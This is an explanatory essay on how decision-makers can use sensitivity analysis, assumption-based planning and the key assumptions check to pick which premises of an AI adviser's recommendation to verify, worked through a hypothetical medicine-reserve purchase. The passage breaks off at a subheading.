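# Using Sensitivity Analysis to Choose Which Premises of an AI Recommendation to Verify

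## The problem of checking a recommendation with limited time

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a calculation's result changes when its inputs change. Engineers, economists and health planners use it to find out which of their estimates matter. A newer use is checking the recommendations of AI systems, which can propose a course of action in seconds and support it with more facts and estimates than anyone has time to check. Sensitivity analysis helps the decision-maker find the few facts and estimates that the choice depends on and check those first.

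A *recommendation* is advice to take one course of action rather than another. The *adviser* is the AI system that gives it, and the *decision-maker* is the person or body that chooses whether to follow it. A *premise* is any factual claim, estimate or assumption on which the recommendation rests, whether or not the adviser states it. Suppose an adviser tells a health ministry to buy a reserve of an essential medicine. A stated premise might be that shortages have become more common. An unstated premise might be that the medicine will keep for as long as the ministry plans to store it. *Verification* means comparing a premise with evidence that does not come from the adviser, for instance by ringing the manufacturer or reading the statute. The *verification budget* is the time, money or expert attention available for verification.

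### True premises and conclusions that follow

A recommendation can be wrong because it rests on false premises, or because its conclusion does not follow from true ones. A political quarrel in South Korea in October 2026 shows how easily people confuse the two.

President Lee Jae Myung decided that the heads of two agencies, the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, should attend cabinet meetings. He answered his critics by posting replies from Google's chatbot Gemini. According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026), the replies rejected the critics' claim as contrary to the Government Organization Act, which places both agencies under the president's authority. Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions and got answers that suited them, including that attendance could make the investigators look less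 independent and that regular attendance was inappropriate. Lee's office replied that he had used Gemini to check facts about laws and had not asked it how to govern.

If the Act does place the agencies under the president, a lawyer could confirm that in minutes. But this would not settle whether the agency heads should attend, since a president can have authority over an investigative agency and still have good reason to exclude its head from the meeting. The conclusion that they should attend needs another premise, such as "the head of any agency under the president's authority ought to attend", which further reading of the statute would not supply. Writing that premise down lets the decision-maker see that it is open to doubt.

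Checking whether a recommendation's premises are true tends to take most of the available time, because it requires finding information outside the document. A careful reading is usually enough to tell whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Governments that already take such advice

The clearest case of 2026 is the United Arab Emirates, whose cabinet approved a system named the Cabinet AI Advisor on 2 September. The state news agency WAM's report, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet and present recommendations drawn from an approved set of inputs and sources. This usefully limits where a premise can come from, but an approved source can be out of date or wrong on the point at issue.

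In November the same cabinet adopted a strategy for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that one target is to at least halve the time needed to carry out government operations and develop strategies. These announcements of the government's own aims show pressure to work faster, but they are not evidence of how well the advice works. If the time for checking shrinks too, each recommendation gets a smaller verification budget. Sultan AlRaeesi, an Emirati specialist in AI policy, said in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) that the growing role of AI in policymaking should come with clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

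The best study of how senior officials respond to such advice is already old. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) reported research by CETaS, the security research centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts and other officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced an invented threat to an election. The officials received fictitious output from a machine-learning classifier. They thought it was good enough to start an investigation but not, on its own, for high-stakes action, and they asked for corroboration from sources that a person could interpret. One participant felt unable to decide at all because they knew too little about AI.

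The study also noted that corroborating AI output by hand could be "highly time consuming" and could use up the time the AI had saved. Hughes and colleagues add that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed, so they may be less cautious at work than they were in the study. The researchers also expected officials to ask for less assurance as they got used to AI.

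Since then AI has spread through British government work, though unevenly. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. Ministers who don't use chatbots can still be reading AI output in their briefings. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), published in the *New Statesman*, reported that officials were using AI to summarise these briefings, though most of the interviewees asked not to be named, which makes the scale hard to judge. In March 2025, PHIA, the body that sets standards for British intelligence assessment, published common standards that require analysts to reference their products fully (PHIA, 2025). References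 make a check easier to start, but someone still has to follow them.

For a review of the British water sector, a government tool named Consult sorted more than 50,000 public responses into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes these figures to the government. At one minute per response, 22 hours is enough to check 1,320 responses, or less than 3% of the total. Sorting responses is a more modest task than recommending a policy, and a 3% sample may be enough to check it. But the proportion illustrates how little of an AI's output people may have examined when it is described as checked by a human.

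### What a partial check shows

In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model what a decision-maker should believe about a document after checking a small part of it and finding nothing wrong. They call this situation bounded verification.

In the model, a document contains several claims. A sound document has no false or unsupported claims, while a flawed one has a fixed number of them, say two. A checker picks five claims at random and passes the document if all five hold up. Sound documents always pass, and a flawed document passes only if neither bad claim is among the five.

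If the document contains 10 claims, two of them false, a reader who checks five at random has a 0.22 chance of missing both errors (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6). If it contains 70 more true claims and the same two errors, five random checks have a 0.88 chance of missing both (78/80 × 77/79 × 76/78 × 75/77 × 74/76).

To get from there to a belief about the document, the model needs a starting point, and Bańka and Chudziak assume that before the check a document is as likely to be sound as flawed. Take 100 sound and 100 flawed documents. At 10 claims each, all 100 sound ones pass and so do 22 flawed ones, so a document that passes is sound with probability 100/122, or 0.82. At 80 claims, 88 flawed ones get through and the probability is 100/188, or 0.53. Their formula gives these values for two bad claims and five checks:

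| Claims in the document | Chance that a flawed document passes | Probability that a passing document is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

In the last row, five successful checks raise the checker's confidence from 0.50 to 0.53, so the checker has learned almost nothing. The same is true when the checker starts with more trust. Somebody who began 90% sure that an 80-claim document was sound would end 91% sure.

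Whether passing the check is enough to justify acting on a document depends on the stakes. If acting on a flawed document does four times as much harm as acting on a sound one does good, the decision-maker should act only when the probability of soundness is at least 0.8. Checking five claims is enough to reach that probability for the 10-claim document, but not for one with 20 claims. With 80 claims, the checker would have to examine 40. The number of checks needed grows roughly in proportion to the document's length, and an AI system can very easily make a document longer.

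The dilution is worst when errors are few. When one in five claims was bad regardless of the document's length, the probability that a passing document was sound fell only from 0.82 to 0.76 as the document grew from 10 to 80 claims. The difficult case is therefore the generally accurate adviser that makes an occasional mistake, which is also the kind people are most inclined to trust.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on documents that they assembled from two benchmarks, FEVEROUS and FEVER, whose claims are labelled to show whether evidence supports them. The results matched the formula closely, which was almost inevitable because the simulated checker drew claims at random and read the correct answer off the label. The experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they did not measure how often real AI advice contains errors or how often a human checker would recognise one. If a checker sometimes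 overlooks a false claim, a pass is worth even less than the table indicates.

The paper also acknowledges a limitation that matters more here, which is that some claims in real documents are more important than others. In the model, every false claim is equally bad and every claim is equally worth checking. Suppose the ministry's 80-claim briefing gets the year a supplier was founded wrong. The document is then flawed by the model's definition, but the error doesn't affect whether the ministry should buy. An error in the estimated chance of a shortage might change that decision. If the checker can tell which claims could change the decision, there is no reason to pick claims at random, and the other 70 or so claims no longer reduce the chance of finding an error that matters.

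Bańka and Chudziak suggest limiting the length of AI output as a remedy. A shorter briefing has fewer claims to check, but the recommendation may rest on just as many premises, with more of them unstated.

### The medicine reserve in numbers

To choose checks deliberately, a decision-maker needs to understand how the premises combine to produce the recommendation. Decision analysis, the study of choices under uncertainty, explains this using four ideas. An *option* is a course of action the decision-maker can take. A *payoff* is what an option brings if events go a certain way. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely those events are. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

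The ministry can either buy the reserve or not. All amounts are invented and in millions of euros. The adviser estimates that a shortage has a 30% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000. It also estimates that the reserve would cost 120 and prevent 60% of that loss.

Without the reserve, the ministry faces a 0.30 chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 300. With it, the ministry pays 120 whatever happens, and a shortage still costs the 400 that the reserve cannot prevent. That adds an expected 120, for a total of 240. Buying comes out ahead by 60. A single formula gives the same result:

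Net benefit = p × L × r − C = 0.30 × 1,000 × 0.60 − 120 = +60

Here p is the chance of a shortage, L the loss, r the share of the loss prevented and C the price. The adviser recommends buying, and *net benefit* is the expected gain from buying rather than not buying, so not buying scores 0. The formula weights every euro equally, so a ministry that fears a severe shortage more than the figure of 1,000 reflects might reasonably buy even at a negative net benefit.

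However long the briefing, the choice now runs through four numbers. None of them is certain:

| Input | Adviser's estimate | What the true value might be |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a shortage | 0.30 | 0.10 or 0.50, equally likely |
| L, loss in a shortage | 1,000 | 800 or 1,200, equally likely |
| r, share of the loss prevented | 0.60 | 0.35 (probability 0.2) or 0.6625 (probability 0.8) |
| C, price | 120 | 500 (probability 0.05) or 100 (probability 0.95) |

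Each estimate is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For the price, 0.05 × 500 plus 0.95 × 100 makes 120. The example also assumes that the inputs are independent, so the ministry learns nothing about the others by learning one. This is a simplification, since a fragile supply chain could make shortages both more likely and more costly. But it lets the ministry multiply the averages, and the expected net benefit over all the possibilities is still +60.

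Two possible values for each of four inputs make 16 combinations, with net benefits ranging from −472 to +297.5. The adviser's figure is +60. Buying is worse than not buying whenever the chance of a shortage is 0.10 or the price is 500. These combinations have a total probability of 0.525, so if the ministry knew the true value of all four inputs, it would decline to buy slightly more often than not. The average still favours buying because, when the price is 100, buying can gain nearly 300 and lose at most 72.

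## What makes a premise load-bearing

A wrong price could make buying the reserve a mistake, unlike a wrong founding year for a supplier. If the price is 500 instead of 120, the net benefit falls from +60 to −320. The price is a *load-bearing premise*, one whose falsity would change which option is best. It is also a *vulnerable premise*, one that could plausibly turn out false.

### Assumption-based planning

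Both terms come from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army. It starts from an existing plan and looks for the beliefs about the future that the plan depends on. Dewar recalls in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) that he and his colleague Morlie Levin began the work in 1987. The Army was then planning 30 years ahead by extending current trends, and within a few years the end of the Cold War had ended many of those trends.

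In the 1993 report *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues call an assumption important if "its negation would lead to significant changes" in an organisation's plans or operations. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. In his later book with the same main title, Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which he described as applying to the assumptions on which the plan's success most heavily rests.

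The 1993 wording suits a recommendation better, because a premise can affect how well a plan turns out without affecting whether it is the best plan. Suppose a shortage would cost 1,200 instead of 1,000. The ministry's expected cost with the reserve rises from 240 to 264, so buying is more expensive than the adviser said. But the expected cost without the reserve rises from 300 to 360, so buying now saves an expected 96 instead of 60.

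The method has five steps. RAND's researchers applied them to a 1990 draft of the Army's future doctrine, its official account of how it intends to fight.

1. *List the assumptions.* Dewar and colleagues read the draft, interviewed the officers who had developed it and agreed with them on 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these. The other eight were implicit, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective.
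2. *Find those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.* The researchers asked 16 experts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible, and the researchers matched these changes to the assumptions they would overturn. Four assumptions went forward.
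3. *Define signposts*, which are events that would show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. For the long-range weapons, one signpost was a public demonstration of technology that could defeat stealth or precision guidance.
4. *Define shaping actions*, which usually aim to keep an assumption true. Here the main one was to spend research money on overcoming such countermeasures.
5. *Define hedging actions*, which prepare for an assumption's failure. One of the four assumptions was that the Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. Participants in a workshop imagined a world in which the United Nations had taken over that role, redesigned the Army around a combat force of only three to five divisions, and worked out what the Army should do at once to be ready for such a change.

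A decision-maker who is choosing what to verify mainly needs the first two steps. Signposts, shaping and hedging help with load-bearing premises that nobody can settle in advance. The ministry can't look up whether there will be a shortage, but it can negotiate a right to resell the stock.

The evidence that the method improves plans is thin. According to Dewar, RAND found in 1987 that proposed doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and this finding led the Army to address the assumption explicitly. The lead then became more secure, so the case can't show that the change prevented a failure. Dewar accepts that prevented surprises are hard to count. The 1993 report proposed asking instead whether planners found the method useful, and several parts of the Army did. That supports the method as an aid to thinking, but it doesn't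 show that the plans worked better.

### Three meanings of "depends on"

Saying that a recommendation depends on a premise can mean three things: the argument as written fails without it, another option would be best without it, or the adviser would have given a different answer without it. A recommendation often depends on a premise in some of these senses but not others. A premise is load-bearing only if the ranking of the options depends on it.

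Suppose the briefing argues that the ministry should buy because the country's only factory for the medicine has closed, which leaves supply reliant on imports and makes shortages likely. If the factory is open, this argument fails. But the factory may be tiny, and the record of past shortages may support the 30% estimate on its own. In that case buying is still the best option, so the false premise was not load-bearing.

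The medicine's shelf life, by contrast, matters to the recommendation even though the briefing doesn't mention it. A checker could confirm every sentence in the briefing without noticing the omission. But if the stock expires before a shortage comes, the ministry will have spent 120 and prevented none of the loss.

Whether a premise is load-bearing is also a separate question from what drives the adviser's output. Suppose an official mentioned in the request that the minister would like a reserve, and that without this remark the adviser would have recommended against buying. The output then depended on the minister's wishes, which are not part of the net benefit. Conversely, an adviser might recommend buying no matter what price the official enters, even though the ranking depends heavily on the price. Experiments on the model are needed to learn what drives its output, whereas identifying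 load-bearing premises requires an analysis of the decision. A ministry that discovered the remark's effect would have good reason to distrust the adviser but would still not know whether to buy.

Military staffs face a similar confusion. *The Joker Is Wild* (Marshall, 2011), an article by a retired Army National Guard general, recommends asking "So what?" about every assumption, meaning whether doing without it would fundamentally change the decision or the plan. Marshall points out that a planner may need an assumption to complete one portion of a plan even though it has no effect on whether the mission succeeds.

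### Properties that load-bearing premises need not have

Being the most doubtful, conspicuous or disputed premise, or the easiest to look up, doesn't make a premise load-bearing, though a checker with little time may choose what to verify on those grounds.

The loss from a shortage is *uncertain*, since it could be 800 or 1,200. With the other inputs at the adviser's estimates, the net benefit is +24 at 800 and +96 at 1,200, so buying is best either way. Few numerical estimates are exactly right, so the premise worth examining is that the number lies on the right side of its *flip value*, the value at which the best option changes. If the loss were only 600, the net benefit would be −12 and buying would no longer be best. The premise that the loss is large enough to justify the price is therefore load-bearing, but it is not vulnerable if the loss can't be below 800.

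One *prominent* assumption in the Army's draft doctrine was that American forces would fight alongside those of other nations, and the Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for this. But Dewar and colleagues classed the assumption as unimportant in their sense, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone in some instance.

A premise can also be controversial without affecting any decision. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed tried to connect each assumption stated in the Army's concept for its early 21st-century operations to something the Army planned to do about it. Army planners widely rejected the assumption that Asia would be the region needing most attention. It had entered the document through one person's comment on a draft. The researchers could find no planned action that responded to it, so the Army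 could delete it without changing anything else.

Finally, a premise can be easy to check but make no difference to the recommendation, like the supplier's founding year. The chance of a shortage is load-bearing but very hard to check. A team that measures its work by the number of claims it verifies has an incentive to favor easy premises, even when they make no difference.

Marshall proposes that staffs rate assumptions separately for probability, criticality and sensitivity. This helps because an assumption that is probably true could still ruin the plan if it were false.

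### Hard cases for the definition

#### Two reasons, either of which is enough

Suppose the adviser also reports that a law obliges the ministry to hold a reserve of this medicine. Either the law or the estimated net benefit would then be enough reason to buy, so neither premise is load-bearing by itself. A ministry that tested premises one at a time would check neither, even though both could be false.

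The definition works if the ministry applies it to the pair. "At least one of these reasons holds" is load-bearing, and confirming either reason establishes it. It makes sense to check the law first, because a lawyer can look it up quickly. Whether the ministry should buy depends on the four estimates only if the law doesn't exist.

#### Premises that matter only together

Suppose the quoted price leaves out 30 for storage. The net benefit falls to +30. If instead the loss from a shortage is 800, the net benefit is +24. Buying is still best in either case. But if both are true, the net benefit is 0.30 × 800 × 0.60 − 150 = −6, and the ministry should not buy.

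Testing premises one at a time misses this, and Dewar and colleagues knowingly accepted that gap. If M assumptions could each fail in one way, there are 2^M − 1 combinations of failures. Four assumptions give 15 combinations, and 23 give more than eight million. Their planners had to imagine and discuss each failure, so they considered failures one at a time unless someone could clearly show that a combination needed attention. That is reasonable for a plan written in prose. When a formula determines the choice, a computer can test thousands of combinations in a moment, so there is much less reason to leave them out.

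#### Several premises from one faulty source

Joint errors are more likely than they look if the premises share a source. Suppose the adviser took three of its estimates from one consultant's report, and the consultant exaggerated all three. The true chance of a shortage is 0.25, the true loss is 850 and the reserve would prevent half of it. Correcting any one of these figures leaves the net benefit at +30 or more, and correcting any two leaves it at +5 or more, but correcting all three lowers it to −13.75.

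The soundness of the report is load-bearing here, even though no single figure or pair of figures from it is. The ministry should therefore list the source as a separate premise. One event can also undermine many assumptions about the future. In an example from Dewar and colleagues, signs in 1985 that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have cast doubt on assumptions behind nuclear deterrence, the siting of bases, containment and the future of NATO.

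#### An option nobody listed

The manufacturer might keep a stock for the ministry, rotating it through its normal sales, for a fee of 60. If this prevented 55% of the loss, its net benefit would be 0.30 × 1,000 × 0.55 − 60 = +105. Buying would still be better than doing nothing, but it would no longer be the best option, even if all four of the adviser's estimates were accurate.

The false premise was that the ministry had only two options. This premise is load-bearing, but varying the four estimates would never reveal it, because the formula compares only buying with not buying. Adding an option can also make other premises irrelevant. Shelf life could decide between buying and doing nothing, but it hardly matters if the manufacturer keeps replacing the stock. The Force XXI study makes a similar point about actions, using the assumption that operations other than war, such as peacekeeping,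 would require many soldiers. If the Army did nothing in response, its plans would depend on already having enough soldiers, but the assumption would no longer be important if the Army redesigned its forces to cope.

Dewar suggests that planners look for assumptions they missed by showing somebody with a different perspective a list of "all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of" and inviting that person to add any that seem obvious and are missing. This improves the odds of finding them, but according to the 1993 report, nobody can know when such a list is complete.

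#### A value judgment

Suppose 300 of the estimated loss of 1,000 is money and the other 700 is how much the adviser values patients' suffering. A ministry that valued the suffering at half that, 350, would count the loss as 650. The net benefit would then be −3, and the ministry would decline to buy.

The valuation changes which option is best, but no document or measurement could show it to be false. The same was true of the premise in the South Korean dispute that the head of any agency under the president's authority ought to attend cabinet. For value judgments, the definition has to replace "falsity" with "rejection", so that a value judgment is load-bearing if rejecting it would change the ranking. The valuation therefore belongs on the list of load-bearing premises, but the decision-maker has to settle it by deliberating, and sending it to a fact-checker would waste part of the verification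 budget. A fact-checker can still establish whether the adviser used the ministry's own valuation or supplied one.

### The argument for checking selectively

The case for ignoring most of a briefing's claims has three steps:

1. A check is useful only if its result could change what the decision-maker chooses.
2. Only load-bearing premises can change the choice.
3. The decision-maker can tell which premises are load-bearing and vulnerable before checking them.

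The decision-maker should therefore check only the premises that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Vulnerability matters because checking a premise that could not plausibly be false will almost always confirm it and leave the choice unchanged.

*A check is useful only if it could change the choice.* This holds if "choice" covers how large a reserve to buy and whether to use this adviser again, as well as whether to buy at all. The ministry may also have to publish the briefing and answer for its accuracy. That is a separate reason to check whatever it publishes in its own name, and the ministry can budget for those checks separately from the decision whether to buy.

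The step "only load-bearing premises can change the choice" is not literally true, because a false minor premise is evidence about the adviser's general reliability. Suppose the 5% chance that the price is 500 rather than 100 is the chance that the adviser misread the supplier's contract. Suppose also that one AI system in ten gets 32% of its claims wrong and the rest get 2% wrong, an average of 5%, and that the ministry can't tell which kind it has. If the ministry then finds that the adviser got the supplier's founding year wrong, the probability that its system is error-prone rises from 10% to 64%, and the probability that the price is wrong rises from 5% to 21%. The expected price rises from 120 to about 185. Even if the other estimates stand, the net benefit falls from +60 to about −5, which reverses the recommendation.

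Reading the contract would still have been a better check, because it would have settled the price and also provided evidence about the adviser's reliability. If two checks take the same effort, the load-bearing premise should come first. Minor premises are worth checking when they are much easier to check, or when nobody can check the load-bearing ones directly. Even then, an error in a minor premise is evidence about the load-bearing ones only if systems that make one kind of error tend to make the other. A system that gets dates wrong may read contracts well, so a buyer who finds a wrong year should read the contract before abandoning the purchase.

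*The decision-maker can identify these premises in advance.* This is the weakest step, because whether one estimate is load-bearing can depend on others that are also in doubt. If the chance of a shortage is 0.50, buying the reserve is best at a price of 100 and a mistake at 500, so the price is load-bearing. If the chance is 0.10, the reserve saves an expected 60, and buying it is a mistake at either price. The decision-maker can deal with this by testing each premise across the plausible values of the others and repeating the test after every check. They can work out what would follow from a price of 500 without knowing the actual price.

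Without a formula, people have to judge which premises are load-bearing, and they disagree. In the Force XXI study, Dewar and colleagues identified 51 stated and 21 implicit assumptions, and the Army asked 36 of its planning units to assess them. The 30 units that replied disagreed widely about which assumptions were important and which were vulnerable. Many assumptions got at least one vote, but 13 stood out as the most important and vulnerable. Such a review can give a decision-maker a starting point, but it doesn't justify treating the assumptions outside the 13 as safe.

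Judgments of vulnerability can also be badly wrong. Dewar and colleagues observe that the military threat in Europe disappeared, although this had once seemed so unlikely that a planner shortening a list might have cut it. They advise planners to keep doubtful cases on the list as long as possible.

Premises that nobody has written down are even harder to assess, because no test can cover them. Intelligence analysts use an exercise called the key assumptions check to identify such premises, but it can't guarantee a complete list either. The argument therefore supports giving load-bearing, vulnerable premises most of the verification budget but not all of it, because occasionally checking a claim that looked unimportant is one of the few ways to discover that the list was wrong.

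## Listing premises with the key assumptions check

In a *key assumptions check*, analysts list the assumptions behind a judgment, including the unstated ones, and question each one. American intelligence agencies use it on their own assessments, and a ministry can use it on an AI adviser's briefing.

### From linchpins to a standard exercise

The idea behind the check goes back to a 1990s attempt to improve the CIA's analysis. Jack Davis, who spent most of his career at the agency, describes it in his introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA book on how analysts reason.

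Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence from 1993 to 1996, spent his weekends reading the agency's published analytic papers. He found that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their judgments, and another third had bad arguments. His remedy was *linchpin analysis*, in which analysts identified the *drivers*, the variables that would most affect the outcome, and then stated the *linchpins*, their assumptions about those drivers. In the medicine example, one driver is the reliability of imports, and a linchpin might be that imports will stay as unreliable as they have been. According to Davis, MacEachin chose these terms because many CIA officers disliked academic ones such as "key variables" and "hypotheses".

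MacEachin's foreword to Heuer's book describes experts who start from plausible premises, reason correctly and agree almost unanimously on a forecast that turns out to be wrong because one premise was false. That premise was itself a conclusion from earlier reasoning, and information that should have made the experts doubt it was already available. MacEachin asks readers whether they have experienced such failures but gives no count of them. If they are common, sound logic and agreement among experts are not enough to expose a false premise.

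Linchpin analysis is an early example of what the agencies now call *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step methods meant to make reasoning visible and reduce bias. According to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2016), the agencies have used these techniques much more since wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* teaches the techniques. Its best-known edition dates from 2009, but a version existed by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, published a companion volume also called *A Tradecraft Primer*.

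The DIA volume's contents page lists no key assumptions check. According to the foreword, the volume repeats the CIA's material only where the two agencies' practice differs slightly, so the omission doesn't mean that the DIA rejected the technique. The volume does contain useful advice on premises built into a question. One of its examples of a badly framed question, "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?", takes the launch for granted. Similarly, an official who asks an adviser how large a medicine reserve to buy has assumed that the ministry should buy one, and the adviser may give a careful answer about size without mentioning that assumption.

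The DIA also tells analysts to judge a source separately from the information it supplies, because an excellent source can pass on third-hand information. The medicine's manufacturer, for instance, is a good source for its own price but may only be repeating a rumour about a competitor's factory.

### The four steps

An online summary titled *Key Assumptions Check* gives the procedure in four steps:

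1. Write down the current judgment, which analysts call the *analytic line*, where the whole group can see it.
2. State every premise, written or unwritten, that must be true for the judgment to be valid.
3. Challenge each premise. Why must it be true, and does it hold under all conditions?
4. Cut the list to the premises that must be true, and consider what information would show each of them to be false.

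The summary also lists five questions to ask about each assumption. The ministry could ask them about the adviser's estimate that a shortage has a 30% chance of happening:

- *How confident are we that this is correct, and why?* Officials may discover that their only reason for believing the figure is that it appears in the briefing.
- *What circumstances or information might undermine it?* The opening of a second factory would make a shortage less likely.
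- *Is it really a key uncertainty rather than a settled fact?* A forecast is uncertain even when the briefing states it as flatly as a date.
- *Could it have been true in the past but less so now?* The estimate may come from years in which the ministry bought its medicines differently.
- *If it proves wrong, would it significantly alter the analytic line?* That depends on how wrong it is, and the officials need a calculation to find out.

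According to the summary, the check is most useful at the start of a project. Analysts can also run it before they finalise a judgment, when they revisit an old one, or when a group has worked on an issue for so long that its members may have stopped questioning their shared view. A ministry that receives a finished recommendation is too late to run the check at the start, so it has to reconstruct premises that an analyst could have noted down as the argument took shape.

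The word "must" in the second and fourth steps can mislead. If a law and the estimated net benefit are each reason enough to buy, neither premise has to be true for the recommendation to hold, so a group that followed the fourth step literally would delete both. It should instead combine them into one premise, that at least one of the two reasons holds.

The opposite mistake is to keep a premise, such as the closure of the country's only factory, just because the written argument fails without it. For a recommendation, it is better to ask at the fourth step whether another option would be best if the premise were false.

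### The Washington sniper

The standard example concerns the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. Investigators initially assumed that they were looking for one white man with military training who drove a white van. *Key Assumptions Check* splits this description into five assumptions and judges each:

| Assumption | Judgment |
|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain |
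| He is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain |
| He is white | Likely, but ruling out other suspects carries some risk |
| He has military training | Possible, but not a good enough reason to exclude untrained suspects |
| He drives a white van | A credible witness reported one, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans |

Three of the five assumptions were false, because the sniper, John Allen Muhammad, was Black, had an accomplice, and drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice.

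The correct assumption that the sniper was male had the same rating as the incorrect assumption that he was acting alone, so the ratings gave investigators no reason to examine one more closely than the other. But mistakes about the two would have had different effects. An investigator who expects a lone gunman may discard a report of two people in a car, even though that report should lead him to question whether the gunman is acting alone.

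The judgment on the sniper's race is the most useful of the five because it includes a consequence for the investigation. Investigators could still think the sniper was probably white, as long as they did not use that belief to eliminate suspects.

*Military training* received the weakest rating, yet Muhammad was an Army veteran. An assumption can be true even when low confidence in it is a reason not to rely on it.

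The *white van* assumption combines two premises, that the witness saw a white van and that the van belonged to the sniper. Testimony from an honest and observant witness supports only the first. With 70,000 such vans in the suburbs, one could easily have been near a shooting by chance. Even if the sniper had driven one, investigators would have had a great many vehicles to search.

Splitting up the description also makes it easier to see how unlikely the whole was. Suppose the five assumptions, in the order of the table, have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.60. These numbers are invented, but they fit the verbal judgments fairly well. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five are true is the product of these numbers, or about 0.19. Investigators who pursued only suspects matching the full description would miss the sniper about four times in five, even though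 each assumption is at least as likely to be true as false.

The example is a reconstruction by people who knew how the case ended. It shows what a good list might have looked like, but a group working in October 2002 might have listed other assumptions and missed these. The list could have stopped investigators from ruling out a blue Caprice, but it would not have led them to one.

### What the finished list contains and what it lacks

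A completed check gives the decision-maker a list of assumptions, a judgment of how well founded each one is, and the signs that would undermine it. For the medicine reserve, part of the result might look like this:

| Assumption | Judgment | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The price is 120 | Probably right, but no official has read the contract | A clause that sets a higher price |
| A shortage would cost about 1,000 | Very uncertain | Hospital records showing that substitutes worked in past shortages |
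| The medicine will keep until a shortage comes | Unknown, because the briefing gives no shelf life | An expiry date within the planned storage period |
| The ministry can only buy the reserve or do nothing | Doubtful | An offer from the manufacturer to hold the stock |

This improves on the briefing, which mentions only the first two. But officials who checked the most doubtful numbers first would investigate the loss before the price, although the price is more likely to reverse the recommendation. A judgment of confidence shows how vulnerable a premise is, but not whether the recommendation depends on it.

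The fifth question, about whether an error would alter the analytic line, is meant to address an assumption's importance. Analysts answer yes or no, but the check gives them no method for working out the answer. It also doesn't require them to say how far an estimate would have to move before the judgment changed.

The check probably leaves out options and their payoffs because intelligence analysts judge what is true or likely to happen and leave the choice of action to policymakers. How much a judgment matters, though, depends on the choice. For example, whether the sniper drives a white van matters greatly when police are deciding which vehicles to stop, but hardly at all when they are deciding whether to warn schools.

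The list also doesn't show how much effort each check would take or how much the ministry would gain from it. An official could read the supply contract in an afternoon, but a study of the losses from past shortages might take months. To choose between them, the ministry has to estimate the value of the information from each.

### Evidence that the check improves analysis

Artner and colleagues looked for evidence that structured techniques make American intelligence analysis better. They interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, held a focus group with analysts and read three small samples of finished intelligence papers:

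| Sample | Papers | Papers with a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| Long CIA assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and DIA papers on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

That makes 18 of 63 papers, and most of the 18 used scenarios of alternative futures. RAND's researchers identified only one built around an assumptions check. Others may have used the check without saying so, although almost all the CIA assessments included a note on research design.

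That CIA paper identified four assumptions underlying a widely shared judgment. For each, it set out the evidence on both sides, gaps in the information, what would follow if the assumption were wrong, and any signs that it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix recorded the analysts' confidence in each assumption, any dissenting views, and how critical the assumption was to the conclusions. This last rating brings the exercise closer to a search for the premises that the conclusions depend on. Artner and colleagues thought the paper effective but better suited to specialists than to a senior reader who wanted a single forecast.

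They also found that papers using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, and that papers with an explicit assumptions check separated assumptions from judgments especially clearly. This is weak evidence of a benefit. The reviewers could see which papers used a technique and relied on their own opinion of quality. They did not measure whether the judgments in the papers proved correct. Analysts also choose when to use a technique, so the better papers may reflect more time or more skilled authors. Artner and colleagues presented the review as a pilot and said its results should not be applied to intelligence papers in general.

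The review warns against listing assumptions without questioning them. Many of the National Intelligence Council's papers stated their key assumptions at the beginning but offered no alternative hypotheses. One memo rested on a crucial assumption that the reviewers considered open to challenge, and they thought the memo should have explicitly weighed the evidence for and against it.

#### Experiments on other structured techniques

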